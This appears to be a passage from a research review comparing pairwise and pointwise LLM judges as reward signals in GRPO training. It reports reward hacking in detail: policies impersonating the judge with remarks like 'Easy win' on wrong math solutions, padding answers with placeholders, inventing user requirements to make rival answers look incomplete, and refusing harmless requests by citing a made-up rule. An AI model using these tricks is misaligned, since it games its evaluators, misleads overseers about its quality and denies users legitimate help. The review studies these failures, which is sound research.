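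In this test, comparing or ranking was 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring when two outcomes were clearly different. Every format was close to chance when the outcomes were nearly equal, although people usually expect comparison to help most with close answers. Coarse scores had hidden some large differences, much as in Landesberg's 7,000 pairs.

The game's reward isn't a perfect reference, though. The judges' verdicts often differed from it on whether a landing was better than running out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the craft was already standing still on both legs and missed the landing bonus only because its engines were firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't mention the engines, so a judge that gave both outcomes a 9 was following its instructions, but the tie still lowered its measured accuracy.

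### Agreement and calibration in judging video

*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared pairwise and pointwise judging on about 6,000 pairs of generated videos. Fifteen trained annotators rated each video from 1 to 5 for reasoning, consistency over time and appearance, and the researchers turned the weighted ratings into preferences. Because these preferences came from pointwise ratings, one might expect them to favour pointwise judges.

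The first two columns of results show how often each judge agreed with the human preference, with ties included. The last column shows the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings.

| Judge | Pairwise agreement | Agreement from scores | Rank correlation of scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.0% | 53.4% | 0.565 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 54.4% | 55.8% | 0.568 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 67.1% | 57.8% | 0.655 |
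| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking | 67.7% | 57.9% | 0.626 |

Among these four judges, all but Gemini agreed with people more often when grading pairwise than pointwise, by about ten percentage points. Ties again account for part of the gap. With ties left out, the 27B Qwen model's agreement with people was 73.1% for pairwise grading and 67.6% for pointwise grading, so the gap narrowed from ten points to 5.5.

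Wu and colleagues conclude that pairwise grading does better on agreement and pointwise grading does better on calibration, and they recommend scores for training reward models. Their rank correlation only partly supports the calibration claim. It shows whether better videos tend to get higher scores, but not whether a score of 4 means the same quality everywhere. Pairwise grading also had no equivalent figure to compare it with, because a single comparison doesn't give either video a score. The result does suggest that separate scores contain useful information about quality, which a developer needs to set a minimum standard or track progress.

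Here too, the pairwise judge was less accurate on close pairs. It was right on 89.1% of pairs whose human ratings differed by more than 1.5 points, but on only 47.5% of pairs whose ratings differed by 0.5 or less. The researchers used its verdicts to rank the eleven video generators, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the human one. A method that checked each video separately, against questions with known answers, reached 0.96. A pointwise judge with specific things to check can evidently outperform a general comparison, at least for ranking whole models.

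### Three kinds of scale drift

Scale drift can occur across prompts, across repeated calls or wordings, and over the course of training. Each kind affects GRPO differently.

Drift across prompts can be large. The published figures from Landesberg's audit imply that the judge's average score for a prompt has a correlation of only about 0.53 with the reference average. Some of the variation between prompts is real, since the reference scores vary too, but they leave roughly 70% of the variation in the judge's averages unexplained. GRPO mostly removes this drift by subtracting the group mean, except where rounding or the end of the scale distorts the scores. The drift would matter more to a developer who kept only answers above a fixed score.

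A judge can score the same answer differently from one call to the next, and these differences don't cancel out, because each rollout is scored in a separate call. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges score the same answers ten times at a sampling temperature of 0.7. Even the most consistent judges, such as Qwen2.5 70B, gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time. The least consistent did so 40–50% of the time.

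Ties protect the policy from meaningless updates only if the judge's scores are repeatable. Suppose a judge gives its usual score 75% of the time, and eight equally good rollouts have the same usual score. The chance that all eight receive it is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. In the other 90% of groups, the scores differ by chance and the policy trains on noise.

Repeatability varies with the judge and task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured it over three runs on MT-Bench using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 and 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1, well below the usual standard of 0.8. Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs in 61.3% of cases.

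An average over many answers can be stable even when the individual scores aren't. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ran GPT-4o Mini ten times on 200 examples per task and found 95% confidence intervals only 0.009 to 0.021 wide for the average scores. Averaging 200 scores reduces independent noise about fourteenfold, but GRPO doesn't get this reduction when it uses one score per rollout.

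Changing the judge's instructions can also move the scale. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a silent policy change by telling the judge to "reserve 4 for flawless work" on a scale of 0 to 4 and to choose the lower score when in doubt. If a developer makes such a change between training steps, the judge still grades every rollout in a group by the same standard, so part of the shift cancels out, but some remains because the new instruction lowers borderline scores more than clear ones. Using different wordings for different rollouts in the same group would be worse, because even a wording that shifted all scores equally would then give some rollouts an advantage.

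A wider scale may make a judge less sensitive to wording. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges grade answers on each criterion of a rubric, either as true or false or with a score from 0 to 10. The 0-to-10 scores were more stable in seven of eight settings, both across repeated calls and across stricter and looser instructions. But the measure of stability favours these scores, because a one-point change counts only a tenth as much as a change from true to false.

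Drift over training is harder to measure because the policy's answers change too. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked it on tasks with an answer key, using a reward that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The gap between the reward and the true accuracy stayed flat across the 25,600 answers that a small Qwen3 policy produced in each run. The probabilities were off by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 14.1 for a more conventional way of reading the same judge, and the average reward never exceeded the true accuracy. By contrast, Liu and colleagues trained policies with judges that didn't reason before scoring, and found that the judges' scores kept rising after a stronger judge's scores had begun to fall.

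If a judge becomes more generous over time, GRPO removes the change, because the judge scores all the rollouts in a group at the same stage of training. The reward curve misleads the developer, but the policy is unaffected. The judge can still distort training if generous scores pile up at the top of the scale and tie, or if it overrates a trait that only some rollouts have. Switching to pairwise comparisons doesn't fix the second problem if the judge favors the same trait there too.

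### Averaging over the judge's score probabilities

Many ties come from reading only the judge's most likely score, and averaging over its score probabilities can break them. Wang and colleagues measured the gain. The judges scored answers from 1 to 9 without explaining themselves first, and ties counted as half right:

| Judge | RewardBench, most likely score | RewardBench, average | MT-Bench, most likely score | MT-Bench, average |
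| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 81.6% |

Almost all of the gain on RewardBench came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the averages picked the better answer in 72% of those. Ties had counted as half correct, so raising their accuracy from 50% to 72% adds 3.7 points overall, close to the measured gain of 4. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the measured gain was 7.1.

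Averaging brought GPT-4o's pointwise grading closer to its pairwise grading, which reached 90.5% on RewardBench and 85.9% on MT-Bench when averaged. Llama-3.1-8B did better with averaged scores than with averaged comparisons on both benchmarks, whether or not it wrote an explanation before comparing. Small judges seem less able to use two answers at once.

Asking the judge for a finer score is a poor substitute for averaging its score distribution. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and accuracy fell to 81.7%. GPT-4o still favoured a few familiar numbers, as GPT-5 did on Landesberg's 0–100 scale. But averaging GPT-4o's distribution on the 99-point scale and rounding to a whole number left only 3% of pairs tied, which shows that the distribution contained the extra detail.

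Girrbach and colleagues found similar gains on ten benchmarks of answer pairs. Compared with sampling a score from 1 to 10, averaging raised mean accuracy from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74% to 80% for Phi-4. It also improved the ranking of 22 models' answers to the same prompt, a task closer to best-of-n. For Llama, the rank correlation with GPT-5 Mini's ordering rose from 0.30 to 0.45.

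Averaging lowered Qwen3 14B's mean accuracy from 74% to 64% and its rank correlation from 0.40 to −0.15, so its averaged scores tended to be lower for better answers. Girrbach and colleagues blame poorly calibrated token probabilities. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations raised the correlation to as much as 0.46, so the model did represent quality internally. Developers should therefore check averaged scores against known preferences before using them as rewards.

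Reading probabilities also removes most of the noise between calls. It removes less if the judge first writes a sampled explanation, because different explanations can lead to different distributions.

When developers can't see a commercial judge's probabilities, they can sample several scores and average them. Landesberg averaged five scores per answer on 500 prompts. The share of prompts with a tie at the top fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking a tie helps only if the judge tends to score one of the tied answers higher. A version that scored each answer once and resampled only the top two when they were close reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

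Breaking ties with an irrelevant feature can give a false impression of progress. When Landesberg added answer length to the recalibration, recovery rose by 2.6 points on average across five judges. But accuracy on the pairs with different scores fell by 3.7 points, because length broke many ties without reliably favouring the better answer.

### When a tie is the right verdict

A tie is right when the answers are equally good by the stated criterion. In the runs described in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the eight answers were all correct or all incorrect in 57% of training groups. If only correctness matters, all the answers in such a group should get the same reward, and the policy should learn nothing from them. Finer scores would still give them different rewards. The frequent pointwise ties on IFEval-TweakSet were right for the same reason, because all the answers obeyed the rules.

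The scores tied on about 4,190 of Landesberg's 7,000 pairs, and most of those ties were wrong by this standard, since the reference was also a tie on only about one in eight of them. A developer can run a similar check on any judge by breaking its ties with averaged scores or direct comparisons and measuring how often the results match human preferences. If they match about half the time, the ties lost little information that the judge could have provided. GPT-5's comparisons were right on 78.5% of the tied pairs with a known winner, so its ties lost a lot of information. When GPT-4o's averages on the 99-point scale were rounded, few ties remained, and the unrounded averages were right on only 53% of them, so those ties lost little.

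The reference for this check has to measure what the developer cares about. If people also favor a confident tone when they vote, breaking ties by tone will appear to recover lost information.

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, but these complete ties can be much rarer than tied pairs. Zhang and colleagues counted both during training, using groups of eight answers and rewards that summed true-or-false verdicts on separate criteria. Between 26% and 38% of pairs tied, but only 3% to 8% of groups tied completely. Summing many small verdicts therefore avoids much of the tying that a single overall score produces. Scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 instead reduced tied pairs further in all eight settings. The resulting policies did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, even though the 0-to-10 scores weren't consistently more accurate than the true-or-false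 verdicts.

Checking all the criteria in one call instead of separately can undo that advantage. When the smaller judge did this with the science criteria, the share of completely tied groups rose from 5% to 25% for one policy and from 3% to 34% for another. The same change made little difference on medical questions.

Complete ties do less harm when the judge's score is only part of the reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that if a judge's score is constant within a group and multiplies a reward for success, it only rescales that reward, which makes no difference under GRPO. The policy still learns from success or failure, but it learns nothing from the judge about the quality of the reasoning.

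Pairwise judges can also misuse ties. *TrustJudge* found that most inconsistencies among pairwise verdicts came from ties, as when a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. This pattern isn't always a mistake. If the judge calls a tie whenever two answers are less than half a point apart, answers worth 8.0, 7.7 and 7.4 produce these verdicts. If ties count as half-wins, their win rates are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the reward still ranks the answers correctly.

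## Training runs checked against known answers or a stronger judge

Training reinforces answers that the judge mistakenly favors, so late in training the policy may write answers that no audit of existing answers included. The most direct evidence on reward hacking therefore comes from grading the policy throughout training with a measure that is not part of the reward. This shows whether quality is rising along with the reward or the policy is only exploiting the judge. When the reward is a win rate, its average is always one half, so a separate measure is the developer's only way to tell whether the policy is improving.

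Researchers can check a training run against an answer key or a stronger judge. Persuasive writing can't change a score based on an answer key, but answer keys exist mainly for tasks that don't need a judge. A stronger judge can grade any task, though the policy may learn to fool it too.

### A pairwise reward on mathematics problems

Kenton and colleagues ran the clearest test of a pairwise reward against known answers. The experiment is in an appendix to their paper, which is mainly about debate, in which a second model criticises each answer before the judge decides. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged throughout training and solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The policy started slightly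 below that and soon overtook it.

In the pointwise baseline, the judge read one solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. It voted eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. In the pairwise version, the solution the judge preferred earned 1 and the other earned 0. For this comparison the researchers used seven votes instead of eight, so that both methods used the same total number of judgments.

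Kenton and colleagues found that the policy hacked the pairwise reward faster than the pointwise one. They had hoped that comparison would be harder to exploit, because seeing a correct solution next to a wrong one might stop the judge from accepting the wrong one. They explain that comparison trained the policy towards the judge's preferences more efficiently but didn't help the judge recognise correct solutions, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

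Some arithmetic makes this explanation plausible. If a policy solves 70% of its problems, at most 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of its pairs contain one right and one wrong solution. The true share is lower because problems differ in difficulty, which makes two solutions to the same problem more likely to be both right or both wrong. In the remaining 58% or more of pairs, the judge can't pick a winner by correctness and has to choose on some other basis.

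This experiment was preliminary. Kenton and colleagues give no figure for how much faster the hacking was, and they didn't study in detail what the pairwise policy learned to write. They also trained on the full dataset without holding out problems for validation. This is probably the least serious limit, because the baseline used the full dataset too, and the gap between training and validation rewards under an AI judge was small in their main experiments. A bigger concern is that the result comes from one judge, weaker than the policy it graded, on one kind of task.

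### How policies exploit pointwise judges

The pointwise baseline also failed, but later. In the main experiments, its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained directly on the answer key. Its accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Agreement between the judge's verdicts and the answer key declined steadily, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

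The policy had learned to insert comments in which it impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic approving the solution. About 30% of the way through training, 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. Meanwhile the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible afterwards. The policy answered 2⁷ = 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes next. The correct answer is 704, since the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The judge accepted the policy's solution, which was padded with remarks such as "The judge will understand the core idea" and "Easy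 win".

Tricks like these work on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is why learning to convince a judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. If so, a model rewarded for such a trick on a few prompts could learn to use it on many others, under either protocol.

The same pattern appeared in medicine and science when a stronger judge checked the answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 policies with GRPO. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked each rubric criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share met. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to a separate benchmark.

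For the 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The smaller policies also declined:

| Policy size | Medicine: best score | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: steps 400–600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
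| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

The stronger judge gave all these scores. A gap between two judges' scores doesn't prove hacking, because one judge may be stricter, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

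Their remedy is to omit a random part of the rubric at each training step, with the same part omitted for every rollout in a group. Omitting about half raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's scores late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, which slowed the decline but did not stop it.

#### Which flaw the policy finds

A judge can have many flaws that a policy never finds. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. Their pointwise judges compared a mathematics answer with a reference, but some also accepted a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Their predictor, which they call exposure, is how often the starting policy writes such a pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

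With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge wrongly rewards 60% of the time receives about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of answers and is wrongly rewarded 90% of the time receives about 2.3. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge errs more often on the second.

Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 main GRPO runs with seven judges and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, using a hidden answer checker to identify exploits. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that most often fooled the judge was exploited first in only six. A judge's general accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs,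 but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

The policy almost never wrote the patterns naturally, so the researchers first had to plant them by fine-tuning. In the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples contained the patterns. The three control runs without them showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The study is therefore better evidence about which exploit comes to dominate than about how often hacking begins.

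Once a model learns to exploit a verifier, it can almost stop giving correct answers. In one set of five runs in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

Pointwise training doesn't always end this way, especially with a strong judge. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with a 32-billion-parameter pointwise judge, which had no reference answers, raised the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions from 35.2% to 43.4%. With an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, it reached only 35.7%. The stronger judge had also been trained on the policy's own answers, which helped more than training on another model's. Kenton and colleagues deliberately used a judge weaker than the policy, so their result may be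 weak evidence of what happens when the judge is much stronger.

### Why comparing might speed up hacking

A relative reward may keep pushing the model towards the judge's taste after a pointwise reward has stopped. Suppose the judge, grading pointwise, accepts 99% of answers with an authoritative tone and 97% of plain ones. The tone then raises the average reward by 0.02. If the same judge picks the authoritative answer in 70% of direct comparisons with a plain one, the tone raises the win rate by about 0.2, ten times the pointwise gain.

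GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't close this gap. When the judge accepts 98% of answers, every answer gets full marks in about 85% of groups of eight (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85), and those groups contribute nothing to training. Pairwise comparisons would usually still produce winners and losers in them.

A pairwise judge can also keep rewarding an authoritative tone after every rollout has adopted it. The judge still has to choose between answers and may pick whichever sounds most authoritative, so the policy can gain by exaggerating the tone further. A pointwise judge that accepts every rollout gives no extra reward for this.

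Lyu and colleagues observed pointwise pressure fading in this way. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the rest of its group. After one exploit had filled most of each group, only patterns the judge accepted even more often could replace it. The pressure faded only after the exploit had spread, which was too late to protect the policy.

In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, all the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of answers early in training. They accepted almost two thirds on easy problems. An accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones, because fewer of the answers it was compared with had also been accepted. If the reward were a win rate, it would depend on how often the exploit beat the other rollouts, and a high acceptance rate wouldn't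 shrink it. Pairwise comparison might therefore make exploitation possible on easy problems too, but Lyu and colleagues trained only with pointwise judges, so nobody has tested this prediction in their setting.

The argument is weaker for finer scores. In the science runs of *Rubric Dropout*, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 94.8% of the maximum training reward over steps 400 to 600, yet the stronger judge's score was still falling. Rewards near the maximum can still differ slightly within a group, and GRPO enlarges the differences. Zhang and colleagues, who trained the generator of driving videos, say this is why pointwise scores are easier to hack than comparisons.

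The form of the exploit also matters. A lone brace should lose to a worked solution, which is the protection Kenton and colleagues had hoped comparison would give. But the experiments with planted features suggest that a confident wrong solution can win. Comparison may therefore block crude exploits while speeding up persuasive ones, though no run here separates the two effects.

### Keeping the answer check in the reward

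Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, swapped the protocol while keeping the correctness of the final answer as part of the reward. The judge's job was to improve the reasoning. They wanted to stop policies from recalling a memorised answer and inventing steps to justify it, so they first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B mostly on bare answers to the training questions. They then compared several rewards by accuracy on benchmarks with known answers:

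| Reward | Average after mathematics training | Average after medical training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Answer check alone | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| With pointwise grading | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| With comparisons among rollouts | 53.4% | 49.9% |
| With comparisons against a "hinted" solution | 55.5% | 55.4% |

Ordinary pairwise comparison did slightly better overall than pointwise grading, the reverse of the result in Kenton's experiment, but adding either one to the answer check made accuracy lower than using the check alone. Pointwise grading did better on the benchmarks that matched the training data, by 3.3 points in mathematics and 1.1 in medicine. Most of pairwise comparison's overall lead in medicine came from two sets of health and biology questions.

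Lin and colleagues attribute the poor pointwise results to small judges. When they tested two such judges on separate solutions, accuracy was 53% to 54%, close to guessing. A policy can't improve much by following such a judge, even if the policy never learns to exploit the judge.

The last row of the table shows the researchers' own method. For each correct rollout, the same model writes solutions after seeing the answer in its prompt, which tends to produce the invented reasoning they want to discourage. The rollout earns the judge's reward if it wins more than half of its comparisons with these hinted solutions. Every rollout in a group can pass this test, so the pressure from the judge's reward can fade once the model's reasoning is clearly better than the hinted kind. The method also makes the contrast easier for the judge to detect, and the experiment doesn't show which of these two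 features explains the result.

A test with models that read images gives some evidence against pointwise rewards. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) tried four GRPO configurations with reward models that score one response at a time, to compare them with a model that scores several together. Two of the four led to reward hacking. In one, the policy answered everything with repeated exclamation marks and scored about 0% on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about images. In the other, the policy's hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. A third configuration lowered the rate to 38.5%, so the training settings mattered as well as the type of reward.

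### Tasks without a single right answer

Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble on subjective tasks, which have no objective answer to test a persuasive argument against. That would make hacking easier under both protocols. But one reason pairwise grading failed on mathematics applies less to essays or advice. Two correct solutions are equal by the stated criterion, whereas two essays seldom are, so more of the comparisons can reward a real difference. As the policy improves and its essays become more alike in quality, more of the comparisons would depend on the judge's taste.

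Liu and colleagues ran the closest test, using gpt-oss-120b as the stronger judge on general instructions. It labelled the data for training smaller judges and later graded the policies trained with those judges. Among pointwise judges that didn't reason before scoring, larger ones delayed reward hacking and raised the peak score, but even a 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent the hacking.

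A pairwise judge that didn't reason first also led to severe reward hacking, although it had agreed with the stronger judge on 90.0% of test comparisons. Liu and colleagues don't report that the hacking happened faster than with pointwise grading. Pairwise training took about six times as long on the same hardware, so they tried it with only one judge size and one policy.

A policy also hacked a pairwise reward during the development of a full-scale model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a GRPO reward based on comparing each rollout with a fixed "anchor" answer. With the first recipe, the policy's rating in a held-out evaluation peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. With the final recipe, which still used pairwise verdicts, the rating rose throughout training. The final recipe included a length penalty to counteract the reward model's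 bias toward longer answers.

When Liu and colleagues trained policies with reasoning judges, the policies' scores from the stronger judge kept rising under both protocols. But when the researchers read the answers from the pointwise run, they found that the policy was refusing harmless requests, citing an invented rule against them, and adding a note that praised the refusal. They changed the stronger judge's prompt several times to warn about this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. Rising scores from a stronger judge are therefore much weaker evidence of quality than falling scores are of hacking.

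The policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge learned to add invented requirements to the user's request and then meet them, which made the competing answer look incomplete. GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. On that benchmark's hard prompts, this policy scored 86.2%, while one trained with a pointwise reasoning judge scored 39.1%. The pairwise judge was twice the size of the pointwise one, so pairwise grading may not account for the whole difference. Arena-Hard also compares answers in pairs, so a policy can gain by making the other answer look bad, which it couldn't do under pointwise grading.

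## Training runs whose results were graded by other models

Arena-Hard may have helped a pairwise-trained policy, and *Peering Through Preferences* had earlier found that pairwise evaluation favored a model trained on pairwise feedback. It compared a language model aligned with rankings, meaning choices between two answers, with one aligned with ratings on a scale such as 1 to 7. Evaluators who judged whether each model's answer was better than a reference answer preferred the model aligned with rankings, but those who rated each answer from 1 to 7 did not.

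Ratings and rankings disagreed 60% of the time in that study, for both human and AI annotators. Some of the disagreements may come from tied ratings.

Three recent studies trained models to write essays, research reports or translations and had other models grade the results. All three found that some form of comparison trained better policies than separate scores. A fourth found the opposite, but it used an answer key.

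### A knockout tournament among eight reports

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write long research reports using a web search tool and a page reader. The judge was the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Before training, GPT-4o wrote a rubric of five to seven criteria for each question, and the rubrics stayed fixed during training.

The policy writes eight reports per question. Comparing all of them takes 28 judge calls, so Tournament-GRPO replaces the full set of comparisons with knockout rounds:

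1. Shuffle the reports and split them into pairs.
2. Ask the judge to pick the better report in each pair according to the rubric. Each winner earns a point and advances.
3. Repeat with the winners until one report is left.
4. Run the whole tournament M times with new shuffles, and add up each report's points.
5. Rescale the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then add 1 for each report in the required format.

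The result goes into GRPO's advantage formula. In another version, the judge reads four reports at a time and advances two, and the tournament stops when two are left.

A single knockout tournament among eight reports takes seven calls to the judge. The champion earns 3 points, the runner-up 2, and the losing semi-finalists 1 each, while the four reports that lose in the first round get 0. If all eight follow the format, GRPO turns these totals into advantages of +2.02, +1.07, +0.12 and −0.83. All-pairs win rates would give evenly spaced advantages from +1.53 to −1.53. The tournament rewards the best report more strongly, but it can't distinguish the worst report from the other three that lost in the first round.

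A report's reward also depends on the draw. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best report has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round, in which case it gets the same reward as the worst. Repeating the tournament averages out this luck, so more repeats should help.

### Results after one and two epochs

Yang and colleagues tested the policies after each of the first two epochs (passes through the training questions) on Deep Research Bench, which grades reports for readability, instruction following, comprehensiveness and insight. The pairwise baseline judged every pair once and used the win rate as the reward.

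For the pointwise baselines, the judge gave either one score per report or one score per criterion. The researchers tried both kinds with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They also tried GDPO, a variant that normalises the separate scores before combining them.

| Reward | After first epoch | After second epoch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One score per report, Dr. GRPO | 35.95 | 37.38 |
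| One score per criterion, Dr. GRPO | 36.97 | 37.51 |
| One score per report, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| One score per criterion, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| One score per criterion, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Pairwise win rate | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Best tournament | 52.28 | 55.09 |

After the first epoch, the pairwise reward was 3.5 points ahead of the best pointwise one. After the second, GDPO had gained ten points and matched the pairwise reward. GDPO and ordinary GRPO used the same judge and the same kind of scores but finished 9.5 points apart, so how a developer combines scores can matter more than whether the judge scores or compares reports. The policy trained with GRPO on one score per report fell back to 32.14, almost exactly its score before training (32.13).

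The tournament led the pairwise baseline by 4.52 points and GDPO, a slightly stronger baseline, by 4.38. The paper's abstract gives 4.52 as the lead over the strongest baseline.

The best tournament wasn't the same one after each epoch, and extra repeats had no steady effect:

| Repeats | Pairs, first epoch | Pairs, second epoch | Groups of four, first epoch | Groups of four, second epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
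| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

Pairs with three repeats fell from the best of the ten settings to the second worst, while groups of four with eight repeats rose from worst to best. Yang and colleagues suggest that pairwise comparisons suit early training, when the reports differ widely in quality, and that larger groups suit later training. But pairs with four repeats reached 55.04 after the second epoch, almost the same as the best result for groups of four.

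Chance is at least as good an explanation for the best tournament's lead, because each score comes from a single training run. If runs vary by several points, the best of ten tournaments will beat a single pairwise run even when the methods are equally good. The average tournament is a fairer comparison. It scored 47.1 after the first epoch and 51.8 after the second, only 0.9 and 1.2 points above the pairwise baseline.

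The baseline may also have been at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues shuffle the reports before every tournament round but don't mention shuffling them for the all-pairs comparisons. If a report came first in all seven of its comparisons, an order effect would have biased all seven results in the same direction instead of averaging out.

One logged example suggests that the judge was inconsistent. The policy wrote eight drafts of a research methodology on sanitation in South African housing, and the judge compared them in pairs in two knockout tournaments. A judge with a consistent ranking would have picked the same champion both times, giving it a total of 6 points, but the highest total in the log is 3. If the log adds up both tournaments, as the algorithm does, then each tournament's champion lost its first match in the other. Rescaling hides this disagreement, because a top score of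 3 becomes a reward of 1, just as a 6 would.

### The same reports before another judge

Qwen2.5-72B supplied both the training rewards and the scores above. A policy that had learned only to match that model's grading would still score well, so Yang and colleagues regraded the policies from the end of the first epoch with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. The tournaments in this test had groups of four.

| Reward | Training judge | Other judge |
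| --- | --- | --- |
| One score per criterion, GRPO | 42.79 | 24.22 |
| One score per report, GRPO | 38.60 | 30.45 |
| One score per criterion, GDPO | 40.61 | 33.53 |
| Pairwise win rate | 46.25 | 35.50 |
| Tournament, 1 repeat | 48.79 | 38.64 |
| Tournament, 2 repeats | 49.99 | 42.02 |
| Tournament, 3 repeats | 42.60 | 38.71 |
| Tournament, 4 repeats | 49.90 | 43.06 |

The pairwise reward still beat every pointwise reward, but it beat GDPO by only 2 points. The tournaments look better here than in the main results because all four beat the pairwise baseline, so the comparison doesn't depend on picking the best one. GRPO with one score per criterion fell from the best pointwise reward to the worst, probably because its policy had learned something that the training judge scored higher than other judges did.

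This retest is limited because both judges are Qwen models and the researchers didn't repeat it for the second epoch, when the pairwise reward and GDPO were level. They graded the same policies three times, with standard deviations of 0.1 or less. This shows the grading is repeatable, but it doesn't measure how much the results would differ in a second training run.

On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, the policies ranked in a similar order, but the gaps were small. The pointwise policies scored 48.2 to 50.6, the pairwise policy scored 51.7, and the four policies from tournaments between pairs scored 51.1 to 52.5. Only one of those four scored higher than the pairwise policy.

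Yang and colleagues also ran two more tests, one with Qwen3-30B as the judge and one with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter policy. The best tournament beat GRPO with one score per criterion by 8.1 and 7.3 points after the second epoch. Neither test included the pairwise baseline or GDPO, the two strongest competitors.

### Grading four translations at once

*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied relative grading to machine translation. Its judge reads up to four translations of the same sentence together instead of comparing them in pairs. It writes an analysis of their differences, ranks them and gives each a score that agrees with the ranking. This takes one call per group and can't produce a cyclic ranking, but each translation's score depends on the others in its group.

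They object that separate scores saturate, which they measured by counting how many translations got the highest possible score. Across seven test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave top marks to between 28% and 64% of translations when it graded them separately, and 22% to 40% when it graded them together. For DeepSeek-R1, the range fell from 19–47% to 3–13%.

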